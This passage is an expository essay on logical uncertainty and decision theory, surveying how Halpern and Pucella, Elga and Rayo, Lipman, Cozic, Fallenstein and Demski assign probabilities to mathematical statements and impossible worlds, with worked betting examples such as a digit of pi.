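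### Sentences and what they describe

Another objection is to putting weights on mathematical statements. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev suggested that an updateless agent may need fixed weights over these statements, expressing how much its creator cares about each. One commenter replied that this "seems like a type error". The commenter argued that statements refer to collections of structures, such as number systems or the runs of programs, and that an agent can care about the structures, but the statements are only part of its map of them. The commenter accepted that there might be a prior over structures, perhaps expressed using statements, but not one over the statements themselves.

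If a distant digit of pi is 3, no structure fits the statement that it is 7, so an agent that puts a caring weight on that statement is not caring about any structure. A weighting over sentences could also favour "the digit is even" over "the digit is not odd", even though both fit the same structures.

I would limit the objection's reach, though, to one reading of the weights.

Attaching a caring weight to a statement may well be a mistake, but there is nothing odd about attaching a degree of belief to one, because beliefs are part of how we represent the world. A bettor can be 10% confident that the digit is a 7 without caring about a world where pi is different. The objection also gives no way to price the bet, since a prior over structures gives the true digit all the weight.

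### Finding room for ignorance among possible worlds

If only possible worlds have weight, the sum has to represent the bettor's ignorance in some other way, such as through uncertainty about how the bet came about. In the same discussion, a commenter changed the logical-coin puzzle so that the predictor first tosses an ordinary coin to decide whether to check that the millionth digit of pi is odd or that it is even. Suppose the digit is even. A bet on whichever parity the coin picks wins in the worlds where the coin picked "even" and loses in the others, and all of these worlds are possible. A policy of accepting the bet without calculating the digit therefore wins half the time.

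The same method can value the original bet. Suppose the bookmaker picks a remote position at random, and a tenth of the positions in the range hold a 7. An agent that cannot calculate any of these digits must either always accept or always decline. Accepting is worth 0.2 on average, the same value that seemed to require an impossible world. This depends on the bookmaker choosing at random. If the bookmaker asks about position 10¹⁰⁰ in every possible world, the bet has the same result in all of them, so they no longer give a 10% chance of a 7.

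### Awareness and algorithms

Logicians have also tried changing the definition of knowledge without changing the worlds. On the standard definition, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows all of mathematics. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) describes two alternatives that keep the worlds consistent.

The first adds a condition called awareness. Each world has a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent knows a sentence only if it is on the list and true in every world the agent considers possible. The idea is that people must have a concept before they can know anything about it. This suits someone who has never heard of prime numbers, but the bettor understands the question about pi. The definition allows any list, so we could leave off the sentence about the digit, but the list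 would then record what the bettor doesn't know without explaining why.

Algorithmic knowledge is a better model of the bettor. The agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the sentence if the answer is "Yes". Halpern and Pucella call the procedure sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds. One of their examples of where logical omniscience causes trouble is computer security, where an attacker may be unable to factor a large number even though the number determines its factors.

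A sound procedure that stops after an hour can return one "Yes" and nine "No"s for the ten candidates for an early digit of pi, but for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit it returns "?" ten times. This partly meets Savage's challenge, since the bettor no longer has to know the digit. But a "?" doesn't give the bettor a price for the bet, because the procedure returns the same answer whether the bookmaker offers twelve dollars or two. Any probabilities over the agent's consistent worlds still give each candidate 0 or 1. Halpern and Pucella find that approaches that are equally expressive about knowledge can differ once probability is added.

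### Watson thinks it over

Elga and Rayo assign probabilities only to possible worlds, but they let one agent have several probability functions. They start with a crossword clue that shows four blanks followed by M and T. Two people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, yet only one of them fills it in. The other can use this knowledge to write an essay but not to fill in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent this with an access table, which lists the conditions in which an agent might have to choose and gives a probability function for each. The agent should maximise expected utility using the function for the condition it is in.

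This avoids the problem of long proofs. A competent agent must respect an obvious entailment when it attends to the sentences involved, but no single row of the table has to contain every step. When the agent attends to some sentences, it learns how they are connected and updates the rows on that information.

For Watson to be unsure about Moriarty's sentence, there must be possible worlds in which it is true. Elga and Rayo, drawing on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, point to worlds where people use words differently. The way people use the word "or" is contingent, and in some possible worlds the logical connectives do not follow their standard rules. Watson has not ruled these worlds out before he thinks about the parts of the sentence.

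An appendix to the paper contains a simple model of this. It treats every sentence, however complex, as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether it was true, and then discards the worlds that break the logical connections Watson has noticed. If he works from the outermost "and" inwards, the model gives these values:

| What Watson has worked out | Probability that the sentence is true | Value of buying the ticket |
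|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its parts | 1/2 | £45 |
| Both halves must be true | 1/4 | £20 |
| The left half amounts to S, and both parts of the right half must be true | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| Those two parts amount to "not both W and S" and W | 0 | −£5 |

Watson would buy the ticket at any point before the last row. Besides buying or declining, though, he can go on thinking, and this can save him. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as a choice like any other. He could attend to a new part of the sentence, return to an old one, or think about a childhood memory, and he should do whichever has the highest expected utility by his current probabilities. Suppose he expects that finishing the analysis would tell him whether the ticket pays. At the start, finishing has a 1/2 chance of saving him £5, so it is worth £2.50 before counting the effort. By the third row it is worth 7/8 × £5, or about £4.38.

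So this model meets both of Savage's demands, at least in outline. It can even give the bettor the familiar 10%. If each of the ten sentences "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on gets its own coin toss, and the bettor finds it obvious that exactly one of them is true, then by symmetry they are equally likely. But that result depends on the coin tosses. The universal prior would instead weight a world where people use "7" or "or" in an unusual way by the length of the program that generates the world, and nothing about that length makes the ten sentences equally likely.

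The treatment of language is also open to doubt. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction. Frege's mistake seems to have been about sets, not words. Elga and Rayo agree, but reply that belief depends on how a person is disposed to speak, reason and act across the whole table, so Frege could believe a mathematical falsehood without giving weight to any world where it was true. That may be right about belief, but a bet needs a payoff in each world. Watson's ticket has one because it pays if a sentence is true, and the sentence is true in some of his worlds. A ticket that paid on the mathematical fact itself would have the same result in all of them.

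Even the limited competence the model requires is demanding. In an example Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player wonders whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. The player must give "an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, although a reasonable person might not have done the arithmetic. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation and expect that a realistic account of what people find obvious would be too messy for a short formula.

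Savage's worry about paradox remains. Elga and Rayo acknowledge a threat of regress, because working out whether to think itself takes thought, which uses time and effort. They reduce the threat by treating their rule as a standard for judging Watson's choices from outside, so he need not do the calculation himself. But they concede that a theory that advises people how to deliberate must at some point let them simply pick an option. The economist Barton Lipman wrote about this regress in a 1991 paper, "How to Decide How to Decide How to…". In his later theorem about agents who are not logically omniscient, the sum again includes impossible states.

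## Expected utility with impossible states

In 1967, Ian Hacking responded to Savage by relaxing the logical requirements on personal probability. He thought the worlds that matter in a betting argument are the ones the person cannot yet rule out. Someone who hasn't noticed the contradiction in Moriarty's sentence cannot rule out that it is true, so they break no rule by buying the ticket. On this view, people must be certain of a logical truth only if they know that it is one.

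In 1975, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended worlds that are logically impossible but that the agent considers possible, calling them "impossible possible worlds". Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, takes from Hintikka the point that anyone who models knowledge with worlds must assume either that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, or that some of the worlds are inconsistent. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic but not some theorem must still be considering a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, and such a world is inconsistent.

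### A box and a digit of √2

Lipman's main example is a choice between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, this information logically implies that the box contains $200. A logically omniscient agent would then take the box, but a real person might well prefer the $100.

To represent this person, we need a state in which the box is empty. If that state has weight q and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the box is worth 200 × (1 − q). At q = 0.1, the natural guess for a digit, it is worth $180. A person who takes the $100 must therefore give the impossible state a weight of at least 1/2, or else dislike risk. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, for example, the $100 has utility 10 and the box has expected utility of about 14.1 × (1 − q), so the person will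 take the $100 at any q above about 0.29. We can infer from the choice that q is above zero, but not its exact value.

Lipman considers adding every impossible state to the problem at the start, and finds three difficulties. First, if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, there would be at least 100,000 states, and the standard theory would require the agent to rank every way of attaching prizes to them, which is odd to require of an agent whose reasoning is supposed to be limited. Second, some of the states would be hard to justify. If the blackboard said only that the box contains 200 × 1 dollars, an agent still unsure of the amount would need a state where 200 × 1 is not 200. Third, Savage's theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences after learning any event. The agent might now have to choose among three envelopes after learning that the first holds $10 more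 than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

His solution is to leave impossible states out of the problem that the agent faces, and to use them only in describing its choices.

### Different reactions to equivalent information

The model starts with a set of statements, and the possible states are the largest consistent collections of them. An act assigns a payoff to each possible state. The agent has a separate ranking of the acts for each consistent collection it might receive as information, and Lipman takes these rankings as given.

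Two pieces of information are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible states. An ordinary expected-utility agent must rank the acts the same way after learning either one, but Lipman's agent can rank them differently. For example, it might take the $100 after reading the blackboard, but take the box if it also reads a note saying that the digit is not a 1, even though the note follows from facts about √2.

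This works only if the contents of the box are a contingent fact that the blackboard then settles. If the rule about the digit were part of the act, taking the box would pay $200 in every possible state. In the model, this would be the same as a certain $200, so preferring the $100 would mean preferring $100 to $200.

Lipman's smallest illustration has three statements: a sentence, its negation, and the claim that one or the other is true. If the sentence is "it will rain", the third statement is "it will rain or it won't", which is true in both possible states, rain and dry. Suppose an agent can have $40 for certain or a bet that pays $100 if it rains. With no information, the agent takes the $40. When someone then tells the agent that it will rain or it won't, the agent takes the bet.

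No weighting of the two possible states can produce both choices, because the information rules out neither state. But we can add a blank state in which none of the three statements is true:

| State | Weight before | Weight after | The bet pays | The safe option pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/3 | 1/2 | $100 | $40 |
| Dry | 1/3 | 1/2 | $0 | $40 |
| Blank | 1/3 | 0 | $0 | $40 |

Before hearing the statement, the agent values the bet at $33.33, so it prefers the $40. The statement is false in the blank state, so hearing it removes that state, and the bet is now worth $50.

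### The axioms and the theorem

Lipman derives the extra states from the agent's reactions. Information I is at least as informative to the agent as information J if J follows from I and an agent who has heard I would not change their ranking on also hearing J. In the example, "it will rain" is at least as informative as "it will rain or it won't" if someone who has heard the first ignores the second. Hearing nothing is less informative than "it will rain or it won't", because an agent who has heard nothing changes their choice on hearing that statement. The new set of states has to reflect this order, so whenever I is at least as informative as J, J must be true in every state where I is true. The example therefore needs a blank state. Without one, "it will rain or it won't" would be true in every state and could not inform anyone.

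There are two main axioms.

1. Representability: for each piece of information that matters to the agent, some utility function reproduces its ranking of the acts.

2. Consistency: if I is at least as informative as J, and J as K, then I is at least as informative as K. Also, I is at least as informative as a collection of statements exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in it.

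Lipman proves that a suitable set of states exists if and only if the preferences are consistent, and that every agent with an expected-utility representation on such a set satisfies both axioms. The converse holds for finite problems if either the language contains at least one contradiction or, roughly, the agent cares only about what each act yields in a given state once information identifies that state.

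The representation has four parts: an enlarged set of states, a utility function, a probability distribution, and a rule that gives each act a payoff in the impossible states. When information arrives, the agent deletes the states where that information is false and rescales the remaining weights. Lipman also requires every piece of information that matters to leave some weight on possible states. Without this requirement, he notes, the result would be almost trivial, since the impossible states could have all the weight.

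The consistency axiom excludes an important kind of limited reasoner. Suppose an agent has one hour to think, which is enough to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. Lipman accepts that this agent violates the axiom. This is another form of Elga and Rayo's problem of long proofs, because the axiom requires an agent that recognises each step to recognise the conclusion. The axioms are better suited to an agent that misses some logical connections altogether than to one that runs out of time.

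### Do people choose this way?

In Lipman's model, the equivalent descriptions are descriptions of information. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) applies the idea to acts. An act is a small written program, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google", and the agent can rank two equivalent programs differently.

Blume and colleagues use an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues on the treatment of lung cancer. One group read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. A second group read the same figures stated as deaths. In the first group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Blume and colleagues represent "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests that the agent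 has not connected, so the agent can give weight to states where one is true and the other false. They can also represent a more sophisticated agent by adding the connection as an axiom, and the two ways of stating the figures then describe the same choice.

A voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa provides evidence involving a longer chain of reasoning. The true colour is red or blue with equal probability, and the subject receives a signal that is right two times out of three. The subject then votes along with two computers, and wins $20 if the majority picks the true colour. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3. The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the colour is blue, so it is always best to vote blue. Yet 80% of subjects did not vote strategically, even after 40 rounds. Subjects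 did much better when they could see the computers' votes first.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, explain this by giving the subject some states in which the colour is red and the subject's vote is still decisive. The rules of the experiment make those states impossible. The subject rules them out after seeing the computers disagree, because the subject understands that a blue vote means the colour is blue. This explanation fits the data well, though the experimenters did not elicit the bets needed to identify each subject's states directly.

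### Probabilities on non-standard states

In *Impossible states at work*, Cozic (2005) starts from beliefs instead of choices. He takes a set of standard states, where the logical connectives behave normally, and adds non-standard states, where any sentence can be true or false regardless of the others. A single probability distribution covers both kinds, and the agent's degree of belief in a sentence is the total probability of the states where it is true.

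Cozic's example has four standard states, one for each combination of sunny or not and windy or not, with a probability of 1/8 each. A fifth state, with probability 1/2, makes "it is sunny" true and "it is sunny or windy" false. The agent's degree of belief in "it is sunny" is therefore 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4, but its degree of belief in "it is sunny or windy" is only 3/8. If the agent then learns that the first sentence implies the second, it deletes the fifth state and rescales the others to 1/4 each. Its degrees of belief become 1/2 in the first sentence and 3/4 in the second. Cozic proves that after learning an implication in this way, the agent always believes the implied sentence at least as strongly as the sentence that implies it.

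The published version, *Impossible States at Work* (2006), adds an axiom system for these structures and a proof that it is complete, meaning that every principle that holds in all the structures follows from the axioms. The principles can still be weak, and the structures permit almost anything. Suppose someone is 30% confident that a digit is odd and 90% confident that it is not odd. We can represent this with a probability of 0.3 on a state where both sentences are true, 0.6 on a state where only the second is true, and 0.1 on a state where neither is. The state probabilities sum to 1, although the two degrees of belief sum to 1.2. A similar construction works for any finite list of sentences and any degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

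To get from beliefs to choices, Cozic builds the consequences of acts into the states. An extended state consists of an ordinary state and a list of what each act would lead to in that state. It is standard if the list is correct. For someone who cannot work out the digit of √2, one extended state lists $200 for taking the box and another lists $0, and only the first is standard.

Cozic then applies the maximin rule, which picks the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of taking the box is $0, so the agent takes the $100. Maximin would also decline the bet on the far digit of pi, whatever the odds, because the bet loses in some state. With probabilities on the extended states, we can instead use the ordinary sum, which gives the familiar value of 0.2. Cozic left open which conditions on an agent's preferences would guarantee that it has such probabilities.

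Cozic's main argument for impossible states over the awareness approach is that they leave the choice rule unchanged and alter only the states that go into it. If a choice rule depends only on the worlds an agent considers possible, a list of the sentences the agent is aware of doesn't affect its choices, and making the list matter would require a new rule. Halpern and Pucella give a related reason why awareness does less well once probability is involved. Awareness can represent every possible body of knowledge only if the agent is allowed to consider no worlds possible, and then there are no worlds to assign probability to. The impossible-worlds approach can represent any body of knowledge with a single world in which the true sentences are exactly those the agent knows.

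### What fixes the weights?

Lipman's theorem determines neither the set of states nor their weights. In the rain example, we could add a state where it both rains and doesn't, and still represent the same choices. The weights are even less constrained, because the theorem puts no restriction on what acts pay in impossible states. We can give the blank state any weight w between 0 and 1, and divide the rest equally between rain and dry. If we also multiply every payoff in the blank state by (1 − w)/2w, the agent makes the same choices. With w = 1/2, for example, the safe option pays $20 in the blank state. The bet is then worth $25 and the safe option $30, so the agent still takes the safe option. Lipman's proof relies on this freedom. It gives equal weights to the states it uses, then chooses the payoffs in the impossible ones so that the expected-utility sums match the agent's choices.

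Even if we insist that a certain $40 pays $40 in every state, the blank state's weight still depends on what the bet on rain pays there. If it pays nothing, the agent's valuation of $33.33 implies a weight of 1/3. If it pays $20, the weight is 5/9. It's hard to see what could decide between these payoffs, since in the blank state it neither rains nor fails to rain.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin get much further by starting from different data. They object that Lipman's method requires an observer to know the agent's preferences after every possible piece of information, which Lipman had acknowledged as a difficulty. They also object that his acts depend only on the real states, so offering them to the agent implicitly tells it which states those are. Their agent instead bets directly on sentences. Suppose a ticket pays out if a digit is odd. If the agent would pay nothing extra for a ticket that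 also pays out if the digit is a 7, whatever other winning conditions the ticket has, then it recognises that 7 is odd. When there are finitely many distinct contingencies, these judgements determine a unique set of states with no redundant states. Under stronger conditions, the bets also determine a unique probability distribution. One such condition is that whenever the agent denies that one thing implies another, it can describe a situation in which the first holds and the second is ruled out.

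The payoffs remain a problem for acts more complicated than a bet with a single prize. Suppose an act pays 2 if a sentence is true and 3 if its negation is true. The agent gives equal weight to a state where only the sentence is true, a state where only the negation is true, and a state where both are true. The act could pay 2 or 3 in the last state, so its expected utility is either 7/3 or 8/3. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin consider a cautious agent that uses the lower figure, and a second agent that prefers one act to another only if the first act's lowest expected utility exceeds the other's highest.

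Even where the weights are unique, they are only the weights that this agent happens to have. An agent that recognises no logical equivalences satisfies Lipman's consistency axiom, and so does one that recognises all of them. The agent in the rain example can also lose money for certain. If it owns the bet on rain, someone who knows nothing about the weather can buy the bet for $34, tell the agent that it will rain or it won't, and sell the bet back for $49. The agent then has the same bet and $15 less.

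Lipman regards the sum as the modeller's description of whatever the agent manages to do, and does not claim that the agent's choices are rational. It therefore makes no sense to ask how the agent could carry out the calculation. This avoids the regress about deciding how to decide, but it also means that the theorem cannot be used to advise anyone on how to bet on a digit of pi. Lipman also shows that extra states do not always indicate logical ignorance, because they can represent a perfect logician who violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on states where both have the same outcome.

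Lipman's theorem also has no connection with simplicity. His states are collections of statements, and programs and their lengths don't appear in the axioms or the proof. Someone who favours the universal prior could still use his representation. If the blank state took 20 bits to describe, it could have a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the agent's choices would stay the same as long as the safe $40 paid about $21 million there. But someone who gave more weight to complicated states could represent the same agent just as well. Any reason to prefer one set of weights has to come from outside the theorem, and Fallenstein later proposed a prior that sets them in advance.

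## Building a prior over logical worlds

Fallenstein started from a 2004 paper by the logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman. Gaifman's reasoner has limited resources and considers only a finite set of sentences. Its probabilities must be consistent with any proof whose lines all belong to the set, but they need not be consistent with a proof that uses a sentence outside it. Suppose a proof goes from A to B to C. If the set contains all three sentences, C must be at least as probable as A, but if B is missing, the reasoner may consider A likely and C unlikely.

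This helps explain how a good mathematician can hold contradictory beliefs. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) quotes Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Frank Cole published the number's two factors in 1903. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, his mistake implied that 0 = 1, but he had never done the calculation that shows this.

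### Equal weights for every surviving world

In 2012 Fallenstein turned this idea into an explicit prior, in four steps.

1. Take the set S of all sentences of Peano arithmetic with fewer than 3^^^3 symbols. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high, which is absurdly large but finite.

2. List every way of marking the sentences in S as true or false. Each of these assignments is a logical world.

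3. Describe each world by one very long sentence, which joins all the sentences that are true in it to the negations of all those that are false. Delete the world if the negation of this long sentence is among the first 4^^^^4 theorems of Peano arithmetic, a far larger number again.

4. Give the remaining worlds equal weights. The probability of a sentence is then the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true.

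A short program could carry out all four steps, though no physical computer could finish running it. Fallenstein chose equal weights "for lack of a better idea" and thought the definition of the worlds was the more useful part. Tossing a fair coin for each sentence and then updating on the theorems gives the same probabilities. Elga and Rayo start their model of Watson with similar coin tosses, but they interpret the results as possible worlds where people use words differently. Fallenstein's surviving worlds can be plainly impossible, as long as the contradiction lies beyond the last theorem on the list.

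The sentences A, B, and "A and B" are enough to illustrate the method. They have eight possible truth assignments, four of which are inconsistent. Suppose the theorems rule out those four one at a time, and a $1 ticket pays $3 if "A and B" is true.

| World deleted | Worlds left | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.50 |
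| A and B true, "A and B" false | 7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | $0.71 |
| Only A and "A and B" true | 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| Only B and "A and B" true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | $0.20 |
| Only "A and B" true | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −$0.25 |

The agent buys the ticket until the last refutation arrives. After the first deletion, its beliefs are less logical than they were at the start, because it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, although "A and B" implies A. If the theorems later include A, only two worlds remain, and B and "A and B" each have a probability of 1/2.

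The results also depend on which sentences are in the set. If we leave out B and keep only A and "A and B", three assignments are consistent, and A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. If we keep only A and "A or B", three assignments are again consistent, but A is true in just one, so the same sentence has probability 1/3.

Ten sentences cover the possible values of the far digit of pi: "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on. With no theorems, each has a probability of 1/2, and a $1 bet that pays $12 appears to have an expected gain of $5. Once the theorems include the fact that exactly one of the ten is true, 10 of the 1,024 truth assignments remain, each sentence has a probability of 10%, and the expected gain is the familiar $0.20. However, S contains very many other sentences that mention the digit, and nobody has shown that they leave the ten equally probable.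 This doesn't matter with Fallenstein's actual limits, because 4^^^^4 theorems are more than enough to settle the digit. When discussing the logical coin puzzle, Fallenstein preferred to keep the definition of logical worlds and assume a prior with the obvious property for high digits of pi, which makes the 10% an assumption rather than a result.

### Choosing a policy

Fallenstein designed the prior for an updateless agent, and the decision algorithm uses two sets of weights. One set covers physical worlds. Each physical world has a probability p and a program U that simulates the world and returns the agent's utility. The agent knows the program but may not know what it returns, so the logical worlds supply probabilities for the possible answers. The expected utility of a policy m is

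EU(m) = Σ p × u × P(U returns u, given that the agent follows m),

summed over all physical worlds and all the values u that each program might return. The agent follows the policy with the highest total.

Suppose the bettor gives a probability of 3/4 to a physical world with an honest bookmaker and 1/4 to one with a bookmaker who never pays. Accepting is worth 0.2 in the first world, as before, and −1 in the second. The expected value of accepting is (3/4)(0.2) + (1/4)(−1) = −0.10, so the bettor should decline.

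A commenter pointed out that p could come from the complexity of each world's program. The universal prior would then weight the physical worlds, and Fallenstein's prior would weight the possible answers about each one. This division is sensible because it lets a sum based on the universal prior include impossible worlds without using program length to represent ignorance of pi.

The prior also has to give weight to impossible worlds so that the agent can compare policies. The agent is a fixed program, so it will in fact follow only one policy, and every logical world in which it follows another is impossible. If the prior gave those worlds no weight, calculating a probability "given that the agent follows m" would mean dividing by zero for any policy m that the agent doesn't in fact follow.

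Fallenstein's solution is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before calculating any utilities, the agent checks whether any policy has a probability of zero, and if one does, the agent follows it at once. The agent never has to use this rule. One logical world is the true one, and as long as the axioms of arithmetic are true, no theorem can refute it, so it keeps some weight. If the agent followed a policy because its probability was zero, it would be following that policy in the true world, so the probability could not have been zero. Every policy therefore keeps some weight until the agent has chosen.

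The algorithm also requires a proof, well within the list of theorems, that each U returns exactly one of its listed values. Every surviving world then has a single utility, even if it contains a deeper contradiction.

One reader objected that the proposal avoided the hard work, since it did not explain how to manage the conflict between short proofs that give probabilities and long proofs that give certainties. Fallenstein accepted that this was a separate problem. He had aimed to define what it could mean to maximise expected utility under logical uncertainty, precisely enough to prove things about an agent that did so.

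### Do the probabilities settle?

The limits 3^^^3 and 4^^^^4 are arbitrary, so ideally the probabilities would stop depending on them once they were large enough. For a fixed set of sentences, the probabilities do stop changing once enough theorems are included, because there are only finitely many worlds and each refutable one is eliminated after finitely many theorems. Fallenstein did not know whether the resulting probabilities also converge as the set of sentences grows.

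In 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* restated the prior with a single limit, D. A fair coin toss decides whether each sentence in the language is true, and all the coins are tossed again if the results contain a contradiction of length D or less. Sentences longer than D cannot take part in such a contradiction, so their probability stays at 1/2. As D grows, the probability of every provable sentence eventually reaches 1 and that of every refutable sentence reaches 0. The doubtful cases are sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

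The long sentences whose probability stays at 1/2 cause a problem for expected utility. Suppose the utility is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The usual method multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. But there are infinitely many long binary fractions, and "the utility equals this fraction" has probability 1/2 for each of them, so the sum is infinite. The post avoids this by calculating the expected utility one binary digit at a time. The kth digit contributes 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that it is a 1, so the total cannot exceed 1. If the first digit is certainly a 1 and each later digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected utility is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

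In the discussion of *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction*, a commenter, evidently Demski, argued that the probabilities of doubtful sentences never settle. Suppose the sentence X has a probability of 1/2 at some stage, and take a sentence Y so complicated that no contradiction found so far involves it. The sentences Y, "if Y then X" and "not X" cannot all be true. Y and "if Y then X" still have independent probabilities of 1/2, so both are true in a quarter of the worlds where X is false, and these worlds are eliminated. The worlds where X is true keep their total weight of 1/2, while the weight of those where X is false falls to 3/8. The probability of X therefore rises to 1/2 ÷ 7/8 = 4/7, or about 0.57. Because there are infinitely many sentences like Y, the probability can be raised this way each time it returns to 1/2.

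The post's author replied with a case where this looks wrong. If X is a new symbol that no axiom mentions, X and "not X" are symmetrical at every depth, at least approximately, so the probability of X should converge to 1/2. For example, Y, "if Y then not X" and X contradict each other, which removes a quarter of the worlds with X and restores the balance. I find this convincing for such a symbol, but most undecidable sentences lack this symmetry, and the exchange did not settle what happens to their probabilities. The author also noted that convergence doesn't matter as long as the utility function is computable, since proofs then eventually settle each utility.

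Another commenter suggested a procedure that is certain to converge. It goes through the sentences from shortest to longest, tossing a coin to add either the sentence or its negation. Whenever a contradiction turns up, it reverses the latest sentence involved. Each sentence eventually stops changing, because only contradictions with earlier sentences can reverse it. However, the probabilities depend on the order of the sentences. If A and B come first, "A and B" has a probability of 1/4, as before. If "A and B" came first, it would have a probability of 1/2, and A would have 3/4.

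We can't skip the finite stages by tossing a coin for each of the infinitely many sentences and then conditioning on the results forming a complete theory of arithmetic. Such a theory is consistent, includes the axioms and contains each sentence or its negation. Fallenstein found that this event has a well-defined probability, but the probability is zero, because arithmetic has infinitely many theorems and the chance that the first n all come up true is 2⁻ⁿ. Conditioning on the event would again mean dividing by zero.

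### Using the universal prior on truth values

Equal weights do not favour simple logical worlds over chaotic ones. The direct way to favour simple worlds is to apply the universal prior M to them. If we number the sentences and let the nth bit of a string be 1 when the nth sentence is true, a logical world is an infinite string of bits, and M assigns it a weight.

Demski explains why this does not work well. Nothing in M's definition connects the bit for a sentence with the bit for its negation, so an agent that has learned A still gives some probability to "not A". M even gives some contradictory worlds very high weight. One of the shortest programs prints 1 forever, so the world where every sentence is true, including "0 = 1" and its negation, is among the heaviest.

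M could learn some logic from experience. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) proposed using M directly in this way, and the discussion mentions that M can learn any computable regularity, such as a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 1. M would similarly learn, after a limited number of mistakes, that a sentence and its negation have opposite bits. But an agent might have to bet before it has seen enough examples. cousin_it later retracted the proposal.

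Demski also objects that M's programs must print their bits in order. A program that derives theorems may prove them in a different order, and if it never proves or disproves the 40th sentence, it can never print the 40th bit or any later one. Demski considers letting programs print a position along with each bit, so that (40, 1) makes the 40th sentence true. But a program might print (40, 1) and later print (40, 0). We could keep its first answer, keep its last answer, or throw out the program. Throwing out programs that contradict themselves comes close to the prior Demski eventually chose.

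### Random theories

Demski's prior builds a theory by drawing one random sentence after another. A simple grammar generates the sentences, so short ones come up more often. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, makes this explicit by giving a sentence of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). We add each drawn sentence to the theory if it is consistent with the theory so far, and discard it otherwise. The process continues forever, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually joins the theory.

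These probabilities are fully consistent with logic. A refutable sentence can never join, while a provable one conflicts with nothing and so joins as soon as it comes up, which must happen eventually. If A implies B, anything that conflicts with B also conflicts with A. Once A has joined, nothing can keep B out, so B is at least as probable as A. Every sentence or its negation eventually joins, so their probabilities add up to 1, whereas M loses some of the weight.

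For the three-sentence example, suppose A, B and their negations each have a weight of 2, while "A and B" and its negation are longer and each have a weight of 1. "A and B" is drawn first with probability 1/10. A or B is drawn first with probability 4/10, and by symmetry the remaining draws then make "A and B" true half the time. Any other first draw makes it false. The probability of "A and B" is therefore 1/10 + 4/10 × 1/2 = 0.3, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. Simplicity has an effect because short sentences tend to be drawn early and then constrain later draws.

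Some of this influence seems accidental. If a sentence is one bit shorter than its negation and no other sentence bears on it, it comes up before its negation two times out of three, so its probability is 2/3. A mathematician who had a word for "odd" and wrote "even" as "not odd" would begin with different beliefs from one who did the reverse.

Without the consistency filter, weighting sentences by length does not keep out false ones. Suppose each symbol takes 4 bits. "0 = 1" has three symbols and a weight of 2⁻¹², while "7 + 5 = 12" has six symbols and a weight of 2⁻²⁴. The false sentence then weighs 4,096 times as much as the true one. If we kept drawing sentences forever and discarded none, every sentence would eventually join the theory, so "0 = 1" and its negation would both have probability 1.

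A commenter on Fallenstein's proposal suggested a shorter formula that also combines length with consistency. A sentence y is drawn at random from those consistent with the axioms, again favouring short ones, and the probability of x is the chance that x is consistent with the axioms and y together. Provable sentences correctly get 1 and refutable ones 0. But most random sentences have no bearing on x, and each of these counts in favour of both x and its negation. If a tenth of the draws refute x and another tenth refute "not x", both get 0.9, so the commenter's name for these numbers, "degrees of consistency", suits them better than "probabilities".

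*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the closest relative of the universal prior, a modification that Fallenstein and Demski helped to develop. It feeds random bits to a universal machine and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, it adds every sentence to the theory. A single draw can now add a theory with infinitely many axioms, with a weight that depends on the length of the program that lists them.

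### Impossible worlds in the approximations

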